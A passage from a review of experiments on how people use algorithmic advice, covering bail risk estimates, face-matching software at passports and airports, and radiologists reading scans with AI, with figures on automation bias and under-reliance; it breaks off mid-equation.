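*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the experiment closest to a bail decision. Green and Chen asked 1,156 people online to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each person judged 40 defendants, answering in steps of 10 percentage points.

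Green and Chen built a tool from the records of 47,141 defendants whom judges had released. Its AUC was 0.66, similar to that of tools courts use. Because of the selective labels problem, they left out defendants whom judges had detained.

The participants earned $2 plus up to $2 more, depending on their score in each case:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. A prediction of 50% scores 0.75 either way.

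| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0.750 |
| Description and the tool's estimate | 0.774 |
| Description first, then the tool's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.782 |
| Description and the tool's estimate, with the outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 |

Seeing the tool's estimate closed a little under half of the gap in scores between people alone and the tool alone. No version achieved complementarity. People without the tool scored no better than someone who answered 50% every time. About 32% of the defendants missed court or had a new arrest, so answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, slightly more than people scored with the tool's estimate.

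People did best when they gave their own estimate for a defendant before seeing the tool's. These first estimates already scored 0.772 on average, probably because people had learned from the tool's estimates in earlier cases. That learning would account for about two-thirds of their advantage over people who never saw the tool.

Feedback removed almost all the benefit of the advice. After seeing the first outcome, many participants moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%. The scoring rule penalises overconfidence, so an answer of 0% scores nothing if the defendant then misses court. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy only by whether an estimate was above or below 50%, which may be why feedback looked helpful in their study. The two results suggest that people can learn from feedback how common reoffending is while their individual estimates get worse. This is a reason for caution about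 Berger and colleagues' suggestion that feedback would help people work with AI.

The participants were also bad at judging when to rely on the tool. Their confidence did not rise with their accuracy. In three of the five versions that included the tool's estimate, the tool influenced them less when its prediction was better.

### Different responses to Black and white defendants

The tool did not use race, but the descriptions included it, because judges usually know a defendant's race. Green and Chen measured how far the tool pulled people away from the average estimate of participants who had not seen it:

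influence = (person's estimate − average unaided estimate) / (tool's estimate − average unaided estimate)

An influence of 0 means the person ignored the tool, and 1 means the person adopted its estimate. When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided average, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. For example, if unaided people put the risk at 30% and the tool put it at 50%, participants would raise their estimate to 40% for a Black defendant but only to about 32% for a white one. When the tool's estimate was lower than the average, it tended to reduce estimates more for white defendants, but these differences were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

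The Black and white defendants also had different criminal records, so race may not explain the whole gap. Asking people for their own estimate first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.07. The comparison is not exact, because in that version Green and Chen measured influence relative to each person's first answer.

### Why people rarely change a yes-or-no answer

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found a much smaller effect of advice. The researchers recruited 103 people in the United States, most of whom had served on a jury, and paid each a flat £2 to judge 50 Broward County defendants. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, saw a tool's yes-or-no prediction and could then change their answer. They were told the tool was right 68% of the time.

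The participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. About 230 of the changes must therefore have corrected a wrong answer, and about 160 must have replaced a right one. The participants already agreed with the tool in 72% of cases, which limited the room for change. When they disagreed, they switched to its answer less than a quarter of the time. On average they under-relied on the tool, since it was more accurate than they were.

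The yes-or-no question probably contributed, because it would not show that a participant had responded to the tool's prediction by lowering their risk estimate from 70% to 55%.

In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who saw a tool's advice made more changes towards "will not reoffend" than towards "will reoffend". The researchers concluded that people are more willing to follow advice that a defendant will not reoffend, but their counts suggest that participants made more changes in that direction because they had disagreed with that advice far more often. Before seeing the advice, participants predicted an offence in 1,149 cases where the tool did not, and no offence in only 309 cases where the tool predicted one. The advice reduced the larger group of disagreements by 18% and the smaller by 26%.

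Two follow-up studies tried to make the advice more effective, with about 20 people in each version. Neither feedback after every case nor payment for correct predictions made a detectable difference. Paying people to agree with the tool raised the share of answers they changed from under 8% to about 14 to 16%. Paying for agreement is a poor remedy because it also rewards people for following wrong advice.

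### Scores can move estimates without improving them

Two online experiments from 2019 show that a risk score can influence people's predictions without changing their accuracy. In the first, 225 people predicted whether 40 Broward County defendants would reoffend. They received $1, plus $2 if they were right more than 65% of the time. Those who saw only descriptions of the defendants were right in 54.2% of cases, and those who also saw the COMPAS score were right in 51.0%. A third group, which saw the score with a warning about possible bias against minorities, modelled on one that Wisconsin's Supreme Court recommended, was right in 53.5%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right in 65% of cases.

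In the second experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by 3 points for one group and raised it by 3 for another, within the limits of the 10-point scale. Participants' own risk scores averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. Both groups saw the same defendants, so the displayed score alone shifted their estimates by about 2 points. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. It is not clear automation bias, because participants could not tell from a short description that a score was 3 points too high.

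Discussing cases with other people did not make participants better at spotting the tool's errors. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three, who had to agree on an answer in an online chatroom. After nine practice cases with feedback, all participants saw COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction for each of six defendants and made their own judgments. They received $1 plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

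| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when COMPAS was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when COMPAS was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Groups agreed with COMPAS more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Judging from the chat logs, one reason may be that some groups used the software's prediction as a tiebreaker when they could not agree. Not all of the agreement with COMPAS was due to its influence, however, because people would have made some of the same mistakes without it.

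Groups did have one advantage, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was under 2 points.

A more recent doctoral thesis, *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025), varied the quality of the software that non-experts used to match faces and predict reoffending. For the reoffending task, participants saw 23 items about a prisoner, taken from RisCanvi, a tool that predicts violent reoffending. Accurate software could improve decisions, but inaccurate software disproportionately influenced decisions on difficult cases. People seem to rely on advice when they are unsure, even if the advice is poor. Briefly showing participants how well the software performed reduced their reliance on inaccurate software.

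### From online participants to judges

The participants in all these experiments were lay people. A judge who has handled thousands of cases may use a score differently, but experience does not remove every weakness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed experiments in which judges were susceptible to anchoring and neglected base rates, meaning that they gave too little weight to how common an outcome is. In a 2006 experiment on anchoring, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low one. In a 2001 experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. None of these experiments tested how judges respond to a risk score, but they make it unsafe to assume that judges are immune to the effects found in lay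 people.

The information is also much tidier than in court. Every description lists the same few facts, nearly all of them relevant to risk, whereas a real file may contain a police report, a victim's statement and details that conflict or have no bearing on reoffending. The tidier information probably makes unaided people more accurate in the laboratory than they would be in court. But the descriptions also leave out any useful information that a judge might notice and the tool does not have, and that information is the main reason to expect a judge's overrides to help. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether judges would gain more or less from a score than lay people do.

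Finally, participants only make predictions, which do not affect whether anyone is jailed. In Green and Chen's experiment, a perfect prediction earned five cents. Even small penalties can change the answers. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues charged participants 50 pence for wrongly predicting an offence and 10 pence for missing one, participants predicted reoffending about 7 percentage points less often. Reversing the penalties raised the rate by about 11 points. Judges face much larger and less even consequences for their errors, because the public may learn of a crime by a released defendant but usually does not learn of an unnecessary detention.

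## Laboratory experiments on face matching with software

In the reoffending experiments, participants could seldom tell from a short description that a risk score was wrong. In face matching, the photographs are on the screen next to the software's answer, so anybody can check it by looking, and accepting a wrong answer is a clear case of automation bias. Researchers have found a lot of both automation bias and under-reliance in face matching.

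### Picking a face from a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated a task that staff at the Australian Passport Office do every day. When somebody applies for a passport, software searches existing passports for the same face under another name, and an employee checks the eight most similar faces. The researchers ran commercial software on a database of more than a million passport photographs. In half of the resulting lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces and gave participants 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

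| Group | People tested | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 52.4% |
| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 51.9% |
| Examiners | 7 | 30.9% |

Answering "not there" every time would have been wrong on 50% of lists, slightly less often than the students or the reviewers were, but would have caught no fraud. The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs, and those with more years of service did no better than newcomers. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already found similar results without lists. When passport officers compared photo cards with the people carrying them, they accepted 14% of the fraudulent cards and were no more accurate than students.

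The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was absent, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than the students'. When the applicant was present, they chose a stranger about 20 points less often. But they were just as likely as the others to say the applicant was missing from a list when the applicant was on it. If the same held in a police search, examiners would name fewer strangers but would be just as likely to say the suspect was missing from a list that included the suspect. The size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only seven examiners and their scores varied widely. The study also could not show whether training had made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had tended to stay in the job.

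### Why the strangers are so hard to reject

White and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people made errors on 30% of line-ups with ten faces. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, while the passport photographs of adults were almost ten years apart on average. Ageing therefore explains some of the difference, but it cannot explain why people also did so badly when the applicant was not on the list.

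White and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the strangers' closer resemblance to the target. In the older experiment, people chose the similar faces by hand from a small collection, whereas the software chose the eight closest out of more than a million, or the most similar 0.0008%. A larger database contains closer lookalikes, so enlarging it makes the reviewer's job harder even if the software works equally well.

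An unplanned comparison in the same data fits this explanation. Participants were more accurate when the applicant was not white (52.3%, against 48.1% for white applicants), although people usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match. White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software many more faces in which to find lookalikes for white applicants.

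Face recognition software has improved a great deal since 2015. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) cites government benchmarks in which error rates fell from 5% in 2010 to 0.2% in 2018. Better software puts the right person on the list more often, but when that person is not in the database, it probably also finds strangers who look more like them.

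Later work on candidate lists has looked at the design of the list and the choice of reviewer. *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* (2018) varied the number of faces shown to inexperienced and experienced reviewers and found a large effect on their performance. An agency can change the length of the list, unlike the difficulty of the faces. Individual scores in the passport study ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues suggested choosing staff by testing them. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) then used the candidate-list task to examine which passport employees should do this work. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) included the task among its tests for police staff who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

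White and colleagues shuffled the faces, so their results cannot show whether reviewers favour the candidate at the top of a ranked list. With a ranked list, reviewers see the photographs and also how the software ranked them. The clearest evidence on how seeing the software's assessment changes people's answers comes from one-to-one matching.

### When a verdict appears next to the faces

At many airport passport gates, an employee watches the software's results on a screen and steps in when something looks wrong. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) simulated this job with 210 pairs of photographs, 15 of which showed two different people. The researchers labelled each pair "same", "different" or "unresolved" themselves, making 60% of the labels right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

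The researchers ran three experiments with 30 students in each. They told one group to ignore the labels. They told another group that most labels were right but some were wrong, so it was important to check each pair carefully. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Pair and label | Told to ignore labels | Told to check each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, right label | 81% | 85% |
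| Same person, unresolved | 76% | 74% |
| Same person, wrong label | 72% | 66% |
| Different people, right label | 69% | 70% |
| Different people, unresolved | 63% | 69% |
| Different people, wrong label | 61% | 48% |

The labels affected even the students who were trying to ignore them. Among those who were checking, a false "same" label reduced the share of mismatches they caught from 69% to 48%. But they also rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones, so they were not following the labels blindly.

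In the remaining experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build trust in the labels by removing all the wrong ones from the first two-thirds of the task and telling students after each answer in the first third whether they were right. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than with right labels for pairs showing the same person, and 39 points lower for pairs showing different people. The 39-point figure is very rough, because each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label in that part. The result is still worrying for airports, where long runs of correct verdicts are normal.

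### A shift in the threshold, not in eyesight

A label might distract people from the faces, or people might defer to it because they think a computer knows better. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested both explanations with 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they later excluded for misjudging photographs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-step scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw no labels. The researchers told a second group that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third group that a human had. For each pair, half of each labelled group saw the label "same" and half saw "different", so the labels contained no useful information.

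Howard and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their readiness to give one answer. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F the share of different-people pairs that they call "same", which are false positives. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

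d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling matches from mismatches. A higher c means they demand more similarity before they answer "same".

| | No label | Labelled "same" | Labelled "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| F | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

For pairs labelled "same", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The difference is 1.25, which agrees with the table apart from rounding.

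The values of d′ did not differ significantly, but c was clearly lower for pairs labelled "same" than for those labelled "different". Apparently the volunteers could still compare the faces as well as before, but the label changed how much similarity they required to judge two faces the same. This is evidence against distraction as the explanation, since distraction should have lowered d′.

Deference to computers does not explain the result either. Changing a label from "different" to "same" raised false positives by 8.7 percentage points when the label supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a human. The effects were similar even though 18% of the people asked whether they trusted other humans to identify faces said they did not, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. A second employee who sees a colleague's answer would presumably be influenced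 in the same way.

### Masks and stated accuracy

Barragan and colleagues used much the same test to study the effect of showing less of the face. In their first study, with 150 people, they drew a grey mask over the lower part of one face in each pair. Masks reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 63 and 70%. They also increased the difference in c between "different" and "same" verdicts from 0.21 to 0.45, which means the software's supposed verdict had more than twice the effect. With masks, people wrongly matched 13% of pairs of strangers when the verdict was "different people" and 33% when it was "same person". They were no less confident than people who saw the faces without masks, so they seem not to have noticed how much they were relying on the verdict.

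In a second study, with 497 people, the researchers told one group that the software was right 65% of the time and another that it was right 95% of the time. Its verdicts were random and right half the time. In every pair these groups saw, one of the two faces had a mask. The difference in c was 0.16 in the group told 65% and 0.25 in the group told 95%, well below the 0.45 in the first study.

Barragan and colleagues conclude that reviewers should know that software makes errors. This seems sensible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the second study had no group that saw masked faces without an accuracy figure. The comparison is therefore with different people in a different study. The figures also did not make people more accurate, as participants were still right only 67 to 70% of the time.

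### Software that is better than its users

Random verdicts can show that people are open to influence, but not whether advice helps, because following them brings no benefit. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, therefore used verdicts that were usually right. The verdicts came from a real face recognition network, which made no errors on their pairs, so they created some by reversing its answer on the pairs closest to its threshold. They told participants how accurate the verdicts were. Across five experiments, people generally improved when the verdicts were more than 90% accurate, but on average they were still much less accurate than the software alone.

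Two follow-up studies used the same approach. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked whether people who trust software use it better. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited how long people could look at the faces.

| Experiment | People | Human-alone | Human-with-AI | AI-alone |
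|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, two experiments combined | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues, trust | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues, time pressure | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The verdicts closed about 40–70% of the gap between people and software. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, risk estimates closed a little under half of the gap, so two quite different tasks gave fairly similar results.

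Most of the remaining errors came from under-reliance. In the two combined experiments, the software was wrong on 2 of 84 pairs, while the average person using it was wrong on 12 or 13, so at least ten of those errors must have come from rejecting a correct verdict. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, which first appeared in 2023, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the results with statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine what they know. According to Mueller and colleagues' summary, people performed about as well as some of the least efficient models predict.

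Carragher and Hancock tested whether people are better at catching the software's errors on face pairs that people usually find easy than on pairs they find hard. According to Mueller and colleagues, whether the errors were on easy or hard pairs made no difference to how well people did with the software.

### Trust

In the 2024 study, each person judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with the software's verdicts, which were 95% accurate. Before the second half, 130 of the 160 said they trusted the software to help them. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points at the median, compared with about 6 points for the 30 who did not trust it.

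People who trusted the software did worse when its verdict was wrong. Each participant saw two wrong verdicts. On those pairs, people who trusted the software gave an average of 1.06 correct answers out of 2, and those who did not gave 1.33. People who saw no verdict gave about 1.6 on similar pairs. Greater trust still helped overall, because 19 of every 20 verdicts were right.

Participants seem to have expected to overrule good advice. Carragher and colleagues had told them that the software was right 95% of the time, but participants predicted that they would be right only 81.5% of the time when using it. The researchers could not explain why participants did not simply plan to follow the software.

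### Two seconds to look

Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The faces then disappeared, and participants gave a first answer, saw the software's verdict and gave a final answer. The published averages imply that about 63% of first answers were right after 2 seconds of viewing and 68% after 10. After participants saw the verdict, accuracy rose to 77.6% and 79.8%. The software therefore offset most of the effect of the shorter viewing time, because people who had seen the faces only briefly changed their answers more often.

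A first experiment with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy for help to make much difference.

How sure people felt about their first answer strongly affected whether they changed it:

| First answer | How often it was right | Changed to a correct verdict | Changed to a wrong verdict |
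|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 63% | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 74% | 7% | 7% |

The last two columns give shares of all pairs on which the software's verdict was correct or wrong, including pairs where the person already agreed with it. People who felt certain almost never changed their answer, although they were wrong about a quarter of the time and the software was wrong on only 7.7% of pairs. People's confidence indicated reasonably well which of their own answers were more likely to be right, but it was a poor guide to when they were more accurate than the software.

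People were not clearly more likely to accept the software's errors when they had less time to view the faces. There were only two wrong verdicts for each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. The results also provide little evidence about automation bias in the sense used for the other experiments, because the faces were gone before the verdict appeared, so people could not look again.

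### When mismatches are rare

Mueller and colleagues made the task more like a passport check. Only 16 of their 160 pairs showed different people, and the researchers used the real output of software that got every pair right. They told participants, all Londoners, that about 10% of pairs were mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair first without the software's output and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

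Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling matches from mismatches. None of the 110 people reached 100% accuracy, which they could have done by copying the software's answers.

People who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw scores, and so missed more mismatches. This bias appeared within about the first 40 pairs and affected even the answers they gave before seeing the verdict, presumably because a long run of "match" verdicts had led them to expect matches. People who saw scores became much more confident when the score was far from the threshold and only a little more confident when it was near. People who saw only verdicts gained as much confidence on borderline pairs as on clear ones.

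Mueller and colleagues recommend showing the score for this reason. However, they ran the two versions as separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to them. Carragher and Hancock had earlier found no benefit from adding a score, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which would have hidden any change in confidence.

### People who beat the software

Some people do achieve complementarity. In the trust study, 37 of the 160 participants did better than the software's 95%. Of these, 15 judged all 40 pairs correctly, accepting the software's 38 correct verdicts and rejecting its two wrong ones. Eight other people also rejected both wrong verdicts but overruled two correct ones, so they had the same accuracy as the software.

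The 74 people who matched or beat the software had averaged 85.7% on their own, compared with 79.2% for everyone else. People who trusted the software more also tended to score higher when using it. Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best results require both skill and trust, because a skilled person who distrusts the software will overrule its correct decisions, while an unskilled person who trusts it will accept its errors. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that people who were more accurate alone achieved a larger share of their possible improvement, although in their experiment a questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict who would benefit.

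This minority may not be especially skilled. The software made only two errors per person, on pairs that people without advice got right more than three-quarters of the time, so correcting them did not take exceptional ability. Some people probably avoided other mistakes by luck. Three participants had perfect scores on their own, but made one, two and three errors with the software's help on the other 40 pairs. Each person used the software for a single session, so the study could not show whether the same people would beat it again.

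### Examiners, real images and real errors

The seven passport office examiners were the only trained examiners in these experiments. Everyone who saw a displayed verdict was a student, an online participant or a member of the public, so the results may not apply to examiners. The candidate-list test may also have understated examiners' ability, since it allowed 18 seconds per list, and White and colleagues cite evidence that examiners' advantage is greatest when they have longer to look. Airport staff may have a harder job than the participants did. Fysh and Bindemann report that one person may have to watch up to seven gates at once, and that people miss more mismatches as a session goes on. The experiments typically took between 15 and 50 minutes, and the participants' decisions did not affect whether anyone was arrested or allowed across a border.

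The photographs were mostly clear and taken from the front. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that police often search with low-resolution images, and attributes wrongful arrests partly to people not following proper procedures. Poor images would make the reviewer's own comparison less reliable, and the mask experiment suggests that people then depend more on the software.

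The software's errors were artificial too. Barragan and colleagues point out that a modern commercial system would have judged all of their pairs correctly. When such a system matches two strangers, they probably look very alike, and a reviewer will struggle to see the difference. When it misses a true match, the cause is more often a bad image, an injury or a covered face, which a person can notice. Human review is therefore probably better at recovering missed matches than at catching false positives, the errors that put innocent people under suspicion.

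Estévez Almenzar studied real errors more directly by having people judge 543 pairs of faces that two recognition programs had also judged. When the programs had wrongly matched two different people, participants were less sure that the faces belonged to different people if the faces seemed similar to them in gender expression and ethnic appearance. To use people's time more selectively, Estévez Almenzar's thesis also included a simulation in which people's answers replaced the programs' answers one pair at a time, starting with the pairs on which the programs were least certain. The programs' accuracy was 93.5% before any answers were replaced. Accuracy was higher when pairs on which the two programs disagreed were also given priority.

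## Experiments in which radiologists read scans with AI

Radiology researchers have mainly tested professionals, whereas most people in the face-matching experiments were students or members of the public. They usually run reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of old scans without AI, then read them again with AI after a gap of several weeks so that they forget the cases. In a typical example from 2022, *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, 12 physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart. Their average AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with AI. A 2021 review of chest X-ray and CT studies, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, found that physicians generally did better with AI.

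Reader studies use a much higher proportion of scans with disease than radiologists see in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that standard screening found 5 cancers per 1,000 women in a recent Swedish trial. At that rate, collecting 75 cancers would take about 15,000 ordinary exams. A study can instead use 150 exams, half of them with cancer, but radiologists behave differently when cancer is common. They also know that a mistake in the study won't harm anyone.

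Researchers can also choose how often the software is wrong. They need many more errors than a good product makes to learn how radiologists respond to them.

### When the software is wrong

The best-known test of how wrong AI advice affects radiologists is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI but were simulated. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

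| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study cannot show how they would have rated the 12 without one. Those mammograms may have been harder, but the drops are so large that difficulty is unlikely to explain them all. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

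Advice from people may have the same effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it had, much as the "same" and "different" labels did in face matching.

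In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammogram cases unaided, then read the same cases again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong on 28 of them. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Among the 14 healthy women it falsely flagged, the share readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

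It seems odd that false alarms made readers more accurate. The software showed a score with each mark, starting from 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with marks scored 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the software, and only two did with it. Alternatively, the readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study cannot rule this out because the unaided round always came first.

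The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the software missed a cancer, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without the software. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that readers missed these cancers because a reassuring screen made them search less. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless.

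The software may still help overall. If it finds 80% of cancers, a loss of 32 percentage points on the other 20% lowers overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, which a gain of 8 points on the cancers it finds would offset. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports better cancer detection with AI among 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), their sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, which the researchers treated as comparable, and reading took about 30 seconds either way. With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right areas, but it could make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

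### False marks on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

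Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at the spots it falsely marked. When they saw the marks, they were certain in only 7. The number of certain ratings fell from 18 to 14 in the moderately experienced group and stayed at 19 in the very experienced group. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for these spots 21 times when they saw the marks, compared with 9 times when they didn't.

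The same software helped these beginners find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Each experience group had three radiologists, so all comparisons between the groups are rough. The instructions also gave the software the most influence possible, because the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original images.

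Radiologists may have recommended some of the extra follow-up out of caution, not because they believed an aneurysm was present. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This matters in ordinary use, where only about 2% of people have such an aneurysm, so false marks are likely to outnumber true ones.

### Marks that shift the threshold

In the Swedish prevalence study, radiologists reading without AI recalled far more women, with and without cancer, than the original screening radiologists had. Six weeks later, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had the study radiologists reread the same 758 exams with the AI software's scores and marks.

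The last two columns below give the measures used in the face-matching experiments, calculated from this study's counts. Here d′ shows how well readers tell cancer from healthy tissue, and c shows how strong the signs must be before they recall somebody.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
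| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

The AI moved the study radiologists about halfway to its own values on both measures. They became better at telling the two groups apart and more reluctant to recall anyone. With AI, they cleared 71 more healthy women. They also found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it, a net loss of 23.

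Across the two reading positions, radiologists changed 168 exams from "flag" to "clear" and only 6 from "clear" to "flag". About a third of the women in those 168 exams had cancer. Radiologists changed a "flag" to "clear" more often when the signs were subtle. They cleared 8% of the exams in which they had first flagged calcifications, which are bright specks, but between 17% and 29% of those in which they had flagged distorted tissue.

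Software made the beginners in the aneurysm study more suspicious and the Swedish radiologists less so. The beginners had been missing aneurysms, while the Swedish radiologists had been recalling a third of healthy women. Both results would make sense if radiologists move towards the software's threshold from wherever they start. If so, a hospital that sets a product's threshold also partly sets its radiologists' threshold.

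### Accurate predictions that did not help on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, analysis revised August 2026) tested whether accurate AI predictions improve radiologists' ordinary reading. The 227 radiologists, most recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, read chest X-rays of 324 former patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and lab results, which the AI was not given.

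For each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lung, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reading reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

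The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a finding a very low probability, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when they gave a middling probability, and when the radiologist was confident that nothing was there.

### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

Extra information should not make a person's decisions worse on average if they use it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the answers of radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without AI:

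log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

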